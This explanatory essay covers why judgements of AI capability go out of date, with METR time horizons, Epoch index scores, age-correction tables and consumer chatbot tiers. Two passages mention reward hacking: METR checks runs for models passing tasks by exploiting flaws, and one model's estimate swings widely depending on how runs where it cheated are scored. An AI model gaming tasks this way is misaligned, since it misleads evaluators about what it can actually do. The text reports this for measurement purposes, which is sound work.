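# Why judgements of AI progress go out of date, and how to check one

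## What a claim about AI's abilities has to specify

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do, such as "AI can write a working computer program" or "AI cannot read a clock". Doctors, teachers, managers and legislators use such claims to decide whether to buy a system, regulate it or ignore it. Most current claims are about large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, to respond to what a user types or uploads. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a claim that was accurate when first made can soon describe a system that few people would still choose. Nothing in the sentence "AI cannot do X" shows that this has happened.

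A claim about what AI can do now has to specify the system tested, its configuration, the task, the success rate, and the date of the test. Without these details, nobody can check the claim. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, describes a capability claim without its settings as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It proposes a 13-item checklist for researchers that covers much the same information, from the exact model identifier to the number of runs per question.

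### The system and its configuration

A model release is a new, named version of a model that a developer makes available from a particular date. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, introduced one. A claim has to specify the version because a product name such as ChatGPT stays the same when the company changes the model behind it.

Most developers also sell several models at once, from small, cheap ones to a flagship, and a model's place in that range is its tier. Capability can differ widely between tiers. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs an index of ten tests, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 51 in *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 38 in *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Sonnet 5*. Both scores are for the highest setting each model offers, so the settings don't explain the gap. Frontier models are the most capable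 models available at a given date, so a model that was at the frontier last autumn may be well behind it now.

The configuration is the group of settings used to run a model, including reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. Artificial Analysis measures GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings, from low to max, and lists the results as if they belonged to six different models. Scores can vary widely between configurations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, and shows GPT-5.2 scoring 43.3% at high effort, 52.9% at extra-high effort and 72.9% in a special refinement set-up. Quoting any one of these as GPT-5.2's score would be accurate but would leave out most of the relevant information.

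Tools are programs that the model can call on, such as a web search or one that runs code. The harness (many researchers say "scaffold") is the software around the model that gives it those tools, keeps track of what it has done and lets it work in repeated steps. A harness can also add calls to further models, a majority vote over several attempts, and rounds of self-criticism, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. There is no single correct harness, and Epoch AI accepts that each choice has a drawback. A standard harness makes models comparable with each other, while the developer's own product usually comes closer to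 what the model can do at its best.

The configuration also includes the wording of the prompt (the instructions the user supplies), though how much it matters depends on the model and the task. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that small changes in prompting and scoring method could produce very different results from the same model. Epoch AI later varied the prompt and other settings for a newer reasoning model on 198 multiple-choice science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions. Omitting the prompt therefore matters little in a report about a modern model answering exam questions, but it matters more when the model is working through a long task with tools.

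### The task and the success rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, which lets people compare models on the same work. Benchmarks often suffer from saturation or contamination. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it can no longer show real differences between models. It is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data, which inflates that model's score and can create a false difference between models.

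Even a sound benchmark measures performance only on the tasks it includes. AI systems do well on some work while failing at other work that people find easier, and these differences are large enough to make most generalisations unreliable. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, reports that the tasks models can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software work, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. "Computer work" would be too broad a label for either kind of task.

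The success rate is the part people most often leave out, because "can" and "cannot" seem to make it unnecessary. It is needed because a system may succeed on some attempts at a kind of task and fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who tried one such task once could have concluded either that GPT-5 can do tasks of this length or that it cannot.

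How often AI must succeed at a task before we say it "can" do it depends on what the user needs. If a wrong answer does no harm and is easy to spot, a 50% success rate may be enough. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical or the output is hard to verify. Two people with different uses in mind can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows that AI "can do" a task, and stating the success rate removes that disagreement.

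A claim about an AI model's abilities should give the date the model was tested. The results can come out many months later, and by then the model may have successors.

### Two measures that cover many tasks

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark is little help in following progress over several years. Two measures avoid this problem.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from dozens of benchmarks. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI and still be very good in its own field.

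The time horizon measures an AI model's ability by task length, meaning how long a task takes skilled people. METR estimates this time for each task in its collection, which is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that uses it to predict a model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. The time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

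### Completing a vague claim

"AI cannot read a clock" is a good claim to practise on, because it is widespread and because researchers have tested it. ClockBench is a benchmark of 720 questions about 180 designs of analogue clock. With the March 2026 result that Stanford HAI gives for the best model, the claim looks like this:

| Part | Completed claim |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-5.4, the top scorer among the models charted |
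| Configuration | High reasoning effort |
| Task | Answering ClockBench's questions about pictures of analogue clocks |
| Success rate | 50.6%, against 90.1% for people |
| Date | March 2026 |

The claim should now be that models cannot tell the time reliably, not that they cannot do it at all. The size of their mistakes supports this. When models got the time wrong, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. The configuration is still only partly specified, since the chart gives the effort setting but not the tools or the prompt. OpenAI has also released GPT-6 Astra since then, so as of October 2026 the 50.6% is a spring model's score and doesn't show what the best current model would score.

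Changing any one part of a claim can change the answer, so people can pick scores that support very different views of how well AI reads clocks. When ClockBench appeared in 2025, the top score was 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Scores also varied between frontier models in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%. The task matters just as much. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read about 8% of the clocks correctly in a 62-image test that Stanford HAI describes, but it reached 54.8% on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges in a study cited by The Decoder.

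### How a judgement goes wrong

Mistaken claims about AI's abilities usually come from one of three errors. The first is repeating a result from an old system after better ones have appeared. The second is testing a weak or poorly configured system, such as a small model when a flagship was available, or a good model without the effort setting or tools the task needed. The third is inferring too much from a few tries, either by treating one failure as a fixed limit or by applying a result on one narrow task to a whole field.

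These errors are worth separating because they need different remedies. Someone who switches from an old model to a new one but tries it only once, on a single question, still has too little evidence to judge it. Fifty careful trials of a small free model give a precise estimate of that model's abilities, but they don't show what more capable models can do.

Omissions also accumulate as a result is retold. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, in 2026, with a bare prompt, no reasoning, no tools and no web search. Its summary concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The result has become a class-level claim, a conclusion about AI in general drawn from tests of a particular model. Nobody has lied, and the study may be accurate about GPT-4o mini, but a doctor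 who reads only the headline can't tell that it rests on a test of one small model with a minimal setup.

The headline could still be right. A frontier model with every advantage might fail at the same diagnoses, and the only way to find out is to test one. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Discovering that a claim rests on an old or badly configured system removes the evidence for it but provides no evidence for the opposite claim. People who enjoy pointing out that sceptics' examples are outdated tend to overlook this.

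### Which AI the claim is about

Some disputes continue even when both sides' claims include all five parts, because the claims are about different things. A claim may be about the best system available, the product most people use, or the effect AI has in practice.

Someone judging whether machines can do a task at all, or preparing for what a well-equipped criminal could do, needs to know about the best system available. Most people's experience is with other systems. GPT-6 Astra went first to a small number of organisations and was then due to reach paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers, according to the Chinese edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*; the free version of ChatGPT is not on that list. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar observation in April 2026 about people who had tried free ChatGPT and people who used the top models for professional work, in a post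 covered by The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. A teacher who wants to know what pupils are likely to get from a chatbot tonight should ask about the product most people use, because a result from the flagship at its highest setting would mislead her.

AI's effect in practice is even harder to infer from test results, because it also depends on the people and the work around the system. METR's test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. To estimate from a time horizon how much AI speeds up researchers, METR says, one would have to measure the hours people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining parts by hand. Halving the number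 of interventions a model needs may not halve that labour, because the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to fix.

A judgement can therefore be out of date about one of these and correct about another. For example, an office manager who tried a free chatbot last year and found that it made mistakes with figures might say today that AI is no use for the firm's accounts. If she means the best system available, her evidence comes from a model that is probably obsolete and was never the strongest. She may still be right about the free chatbot her staff use. She may also be right about the effect in practice, however well the newest model scores, if the firm's records are scattered over three systems and a second person has to check every figure.

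## Estimating how quickly a judgement goes out of date

A judgement about AI's abilities becomes less accurate as newer models appear, at a rate regular enough to estimate. A lawyer who last tried the best available model a year ago can work out roughly how much the best models have improved since then without testing the new ones herself. She needs to know how old the model she tried is and how fast the best models are improving. METR's time horizons and the ECI both provide estimates of that speed.

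### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To measure how long a task takes a person, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean.

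METR then connects the model to a harness and adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks. It currently runs each model six times on every task in a larger test set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means passing a task by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. This process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't test every release, so the newest model often has no measured time horizon.

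The curve that METR then fits to the results is logistic (S-shaped) and uses the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write that curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h divided by 4^(1/b), which is always shorter than h.

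METR plots the horizons of frontier models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve on the models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse. No theory requires the doubling to continue, though METR had seen no sign of it slowing.

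### Time horizons since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version of the measure with 228 tasks, up from 170. METR used it to re-estimate 14 models, and the first five rows below come from that release (METR, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reported the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

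| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
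| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | above METR's reliable range |

The individual estimates are less certain than the overall upward trend. METR's estimate for o3 was about 110 minutes in the original paper and 121 in January 2026, although the model had not changed. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At 80% reliability the horizons are much shorter. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours on METR's 80% chart.

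METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from public models on work relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks than the original collection, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

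### The correction for age

If the best time horizon doubles every D days, then over L days it grows by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

A judgement based on a frontier model L days old therefore understates the current time horizon by that factor. L should count from the model's release, so a verdict published last week about a model from last autumn is already a year old for this purpose. The understatement is larger if the model was behind the frontier when somebody tried it.

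METR's January release gives three doubling times, depending on where the data start: 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates are about four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. The table shows the factor by which a judgement understates the horizon at each rate.

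| Age of the judgement | 196.5 days | 131 days | 4 months | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 year | 3.6 | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| 2 years | 13 | 48 | 64 | 300 |

For a judgement three months old, the choice of doubling time hardly matters. After a year, the fastest rate gives a correction almost five times as large as the slowest rate does. After two years, the corrections differ so much that it would be better to discard the old judgement and test a current model.

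Comparing two models released about a year apart gives a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. This 12-fold rise falls between the rises predicted by doubling times of four months and 89 days. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about five times the estimate for 3.7 Sonnet, and the high end is 66 times.

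### Why the doubling times differ

The fits differ mainly because progress sped up. The line that starts in 2019 averages the recent years with a slower period before GPT-4. It also mixes two versions of the measure, because METR kept the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting those models on the new tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR changed its task collection, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early values and higher later ones make the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on the revised ones, which would increase the correction for one year from about 10 times to 17 times. METR thinks the new collection is an improvement but accepts that the two collections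 measure slightly different things.

A doubling time of four months is the careful choice, and it gives a correction of about eight times for a year. The fit since 2023 supports nearly the same figure, and METR tested all the models in it on the new tasks. The interval for that fit is 107 to 161 days, which gives a correction of between 5 and 11 times for a year. METR gives no interval for the 89-day fit, which rests on fewer models and a shorter period, so its correction of 17 times is better treated as a high estimate. The 196.5-day figure is useful for describing the whole period since 2019, but it is too slow for correcting a judgement formed in 2025.

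Suppose someone's idea of the frontier comes from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of about five hours after METR's correction. Doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 40 hours a year later. At the other rates, it would reach 18, 35 or 87 hours. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a capability index that Anthropic maintains to arrive at 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models.

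### What a longer horizon means for one task

An eightfold increase in the time horizon doesn't make a model eight times as useful, or eight times as likely to succeed. METR's curve shows roughly what it does to the chance of success on a given task. Taking b as 1, which is roughly what Mythos Preview's two horizons suggest, gives these figures for a task of the kind METR tests:

| Task length compared with the old horizon | Chance of success then | Chance a year later |
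|---|---|---|
| The same length | 50% | 89% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | 44% |
| 100 times as long | 1% | 7% |

After a year, the judgements most likely to be out of date are therefore those about tasks that the old model sometimes managed or only just failed. Calling a task hopeless would have been right if it was 10 times beyond the old model's horizon, but a year later a new model would have a nearly even chance of completing it. For a task 100 times beyond the horizon, "AI usually fails at this" would still be correct. These percentages are averages over many tasks, so they don't show whether a model will succeed at a particular one, but they help in deciding which old failures to retest first.

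### The rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* covers more kinds of test than METR's tasks do, but few models have taken every test. Suppose models A and B took an easy benchmark, while B and C took a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which allows a comparison between A and C. Epoch does this for many models and benchmarks at once, looking for the values that best explain all the scores. It has since moved to a Bayesian version of the calculation, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

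GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, and o1, released in December 2024, scores about 142, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-5 followed at 150 in August 2025. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. The climb from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months, and a climb of about the same size from GPT-5 to Astra took 13. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

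Epoch estimates that the index has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. Because the rise is a steady number of points, the correction is simpler than for time horizons. It is the yearly rate multiplied by the judgement's age in years. A six-month-old judgement is about 7 points behind, and a year-old one is 14 to 15 points behind, which is more than three times the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

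The two measures agree well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon doubles nearly three times a year, which gives a yearly correction factor of seven to eight. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured, but a reader who has only ECI scores will reach much the same answer.

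The rate may now be rising. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Under the five-point rule, the correction for one year would then be a factor of nearly 10.

METR found more dramatic evidence at Anthropic, whose research it examined for 11 weeks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI's help with the research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam points out that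 much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the frontier, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The figure also covers only one company and includes models Anthropic has not released. It is a reason to check the rate again in a few months, but it doesn't justify doubling the correction for the models people can use.

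### How long hard benchmarks have lasted

Benchmark histories show the same thing without curve fitting. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of its most difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had since corrected the set, leaving 43 problems, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the correction can explain only a little of the rise, because 98% of 43 is 42 problems, which would still be 84% of the original 50.

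ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles, stayed difficult for even less time. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. The foundation recorded 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the neutral Standard harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's headline figure of 99.9% used a different harness, so it isn't comparable with these scores. Someone who concluded in April that AI systems could not handle such puzzles had good evidence, but the conclusion was out of date in less than six months.

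The first and last scores in these histories need to come from the same configuration. GPT-5.2's scores on ARC-AGI-2 varied so much with its settings that comparing one model's score in a plain set-up with another's in its best set-up could show months of progress that never happened.

A benchmark score near zero is also very little help in predicting how soon later models will pass. Models far below a test's level and models only moderately below it both score close to zero, and scores climb quickly once models reach the level of the typical question.

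### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Only 31 of these tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of them, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. With so few long tasks, one or two extra successes can change a strong model's horizon a lot. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. Its low end, 5.3 hours, is no higher than the January estimate for Opus 4.5.

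Scoring decisions can matter even more. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. That range covers more than four and a half doublings, or over 18 months of progress at the four-month rate. For models this capable, the trend line is a better guide than any single measurement, and any correction that gives a figure above 16 hours is an extrapolation.

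The trend also comes from software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. It found similar exponential trends but very different absolute levels. Horizons for visual computer use, for example, were much shorter. The factor 2^(L/D) is therefore safer to apply to other fields than a horizon in hours. Someone correcting an old judgement about visual computer use might reasonably try the eightfold factor, but should start from a horizon measured on that kind of work. There is no good reason to expect the same rate in fields that nobody has measured this way, such as nursing or negotiation.

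### Work on which progress has been slower

The strongest evidence against applying the correction everywhere comes from the AI companies' own research. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real internal tasks on which their systems succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for vague requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates derived from ECI scores and METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

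Part of the gap comes from the way METR measures tasks. Its task lengths are closer to the time a new contractor would need than to the time needed by an expert who already knows the project, and Naam says this difference could be as much as tenfold. But that can't account for all of a 33-fold or 41-fold gap, and a fixed difference in units wouldn't explain slower growth either.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows how performance on the same work changed between March and October 2026. The estimated success rate of the company's agents doubled from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have delegated different tasks as the models improved, so the gains may not be due to the models alone.

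The two accounts are easier to reconcile once the success rate is stated. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four percentages, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two hours and 13 minutes in October. It therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is close to METR's rate. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly changed, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. This is a crude calculation from two points per month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that the agents became much better at sometimes completing long research tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

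Models have had even more difficulty with work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At Epoch AI, Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A manager who decided a year ago that AI could not do her analysts' work unsupervised may have been judging a model about 15 points behind today's best, but on this evidence she would probably reach the same decision now.

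## Finding out which system was tried

The corrections for age assume that the person tried the best model available at the time, but most people use something weaker. Someone who says that ChatGPT failed at a task last week may have used a model already well behind the frontier, so the date alone doesn't show how outdated the judgement is. We also need to know which model they used, with what settings, and for what kind of work.

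### Why heavy users and casual users disagree

In an April 2026 post, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, tried to explain why some people find AI laughable while others find it alarming. He argued that many of the people laughing had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed their opinion from a few silly mistakes. Those systems were too old or too weak to show what the best models could do by then.

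Karpathy's other point is about the work people give the models. Even someone paying $200 a month might notice little change in search, writing or everyday advice, because the largest recent gains were in programming, mathematics and research. Meanwhile, people who did technical work in Codex or Claude Code, two harnesses for programming, had watched a model reorganise an entire code base in an hour or find security flaws. The Decoder reports that Karpathy thought both groups were describing real experiences but talking past each other.

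Karpathy gave two reasons for the uneven gains. One is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, a computer can score the finished code by running tests on it, which is fast, cheap and hard to dispute, but nobody has a comparable test for a letter of condolence. The other reason is commercial. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy argues that technical work is worth more to business customers, so developers put most of their effort into improving it.

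Karpathy offered no measurements, but people less excited about AI accept much of the reasoning. James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford HAI, thinks people overstate AI's role in software development. He still told CNN that AI is suited to coding because it can test whether the code works, and that many jobs have no such test (Eadicicco, *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, February 2026). The explanation also implies that AI could improve faster at writing or giving advice if someone found a reliable way to score its output automatically. Rumours of such a "universal verifier" at OpenAI circulated in 2025, but nothing concrete had appeared by April 2026, according to The Decoder.

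Someone can try a stronger model and still misjudge it if they use it only for work where the improvement is hard to see. For example, a man who uses free ChatGPT for recipes and birthday messages might subscribe for a month, ask for the same things and find the answers about as good as before. He may then conclude that the expensive models are mostly marketing.

### The voice mode that ran on an old model

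A product that looks new can run on an old model. ChatGPT's voice mode may be an example. Willison observed in April 2026 that it "really isn't" the cleverest AI available, although people expect that of an AI they can talk to. When asked for its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end), the voice mode gave April 2024. He concluded that it was a model from the time of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. This is weak evidence, since models can be wrong about their own training. But if Willison was right, anyone who tried the voice mode that spring and mocked it was mocking technology nearly two years old.

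This example is now out of date too. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Voice could now send searches and difficult questions to a stronger model, either GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan. In August the default for free accounts was a smaller voice model, Live-1 mini, according to *ChatGPT* (2026), Engadget's guide to the free version. OpenAI released further voice models in October. "I tried the voice mode this year" could therefore refer to at least three systems.

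### What people get by default

OpenAI's tier names are not self-explanatory. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna is the fastest and cheapest model, Terra is in the middle, and Sol is for complex work. Astra is the flagship of the GPT-6 family. People with free accounts or the low-cost Go subscription get Luna, according to the late November 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's own pages disagree about which Luna model free users get. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on 7 October that free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna, starting the next day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in early December, though it may be out of date. Either way, free users get a Luna model, not the Sol or Astra models in the headlines.

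The three largest chatbot services compare like this, using the latest default that each company or its press coverage gives:

| Service and plan | Usual model | How to get more from the same plan |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | Luna | Select Think, which gives Luna more time |
| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-6 Sol | Raise the thinking level, or use Astra in Work or Codex |
| ChatGPT Pro | GPT-6 Sol | Choose the Pro setting, which runs GPT-6 Astra |
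| Gemini, free | Flash-Lite | No stronger model available |
| Claude, free | Sonnet 5 (mid-2026) | No Fable model available |
| Claude Pro | Sonnet 5 (mid-2026) | Choose a stronger model from the menu |

Someone who pays for a subscription may still not be using the best model. Claude Sonnet 5 became the default for free and Pro users when Anthropic launched it, according to Quartz (2026), so a Pro subscriber who never opened the model menu was using the same model as someone with a free account. Claude's Fable models are available only on paid plans, according to Anthropic's help pages. At OpenAI, even the most expensive subscription doesn't make the newest model available in ordinary chats. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that lead the ECI, is available only in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer jobs such as preparing documents.

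Free versions can also get worse. In April 2026, Google gave free users basic access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its advanced model for difficult mathematics and coding. Since 9 October they have had only Flash-Lite, according to Engadget's *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9*. Subscribers to the $5 plan lost 3.1 Pro at the same time, and the cheapest plan that includes it now costs $20 a month. Google recommends Flash-Lite for everyday tasks such as summarising and brainstorming. Someone who tried free Gemini on a hard problem in April and again in November could easily have found that it had got worse. They would have been right about the free product, but their result would not have been evidence that Google's best models had got worse.

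### Automatic switching and usage limits

For a while, ChatGPT decided when a question needed a stronger model. OpenAI ended this for free and Go users on 11 December 2025, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). After that, GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model for routine questions, answered all their questions unless they selected the Thinking model from a menu, which they had to do each time. Users who didn't know about the menu would have kept getting the fast model's answers, even to hard questions.

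According to OpenAI, free users got a more visible Think button in August 2026. It gives Luna more time to work through a question but doesn't move users to Sol. Paying users choose a thinking level themselves, and on the Plus and Pro plans the fastest level, Instant, doesn't switch to a higher one when a request is complex. OpenAI says that typing "think harder" doesn't change the level either, but many people who typed those words would sincerely report that they had tested the model at full effort.

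Usage limits can change the model partway through a task. OpenAI says that subscribers to the $200 ChatGPT plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro are automatically moved to GPT-5.6 at medium effort, while people who reach the limit on a lower thinking level may continue with "another available model". Free users can send unlimited everyday text messages, but uploaded files, data analysis and images have separate limits. Since May 2026, Google has based Gemini's limits on how much computing a conversation uses, which depends on the complexity of the prompts, the features used and the length of the chat. Long, difficult sessions, which would be the most useful for judging a model's abilities, therefore use up the allowance fastest.

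### How many people pay

Eadicicco cites a June 2025 estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that only 3% of AI users were paying subscribers. The estimate is old, and a partner at the firm, which has invested in Anthropic, expected the share to change quickly. But even if the share has tripled since then, more than nine in ten users are still on free versions. Readers of a survey of the general public should take "I have used AI" to mean "I have used a free chatbot" unless the survey asked which version people used.

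### Turning a tier gap into months

"She used a weaker model" is too vague to correct for. The ECI makes it possible to express the weakness as time, by asking how long the frontier takes to gain the same number of points. This is the model's equivalent lag:

equivalent lag in months = 12 × (gap to the frontier in ECI points) / (points the frontier gains in a year)

When the frontier score rises 14 points a year, a model 7 points behind has an equivalent lag of six months. Its overall score is about what the frontier's was six months earlier, even if the model came out yesterday.

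The table applies the formula to four pairs of models, using the same rate for each. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra comes from the scores Lee reported. The other three gaps come from Gringras and Salahshoor, who used Epoch AI's scores from April 2026.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Equivalent lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 3 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.9 | 7 months |
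| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10 months |
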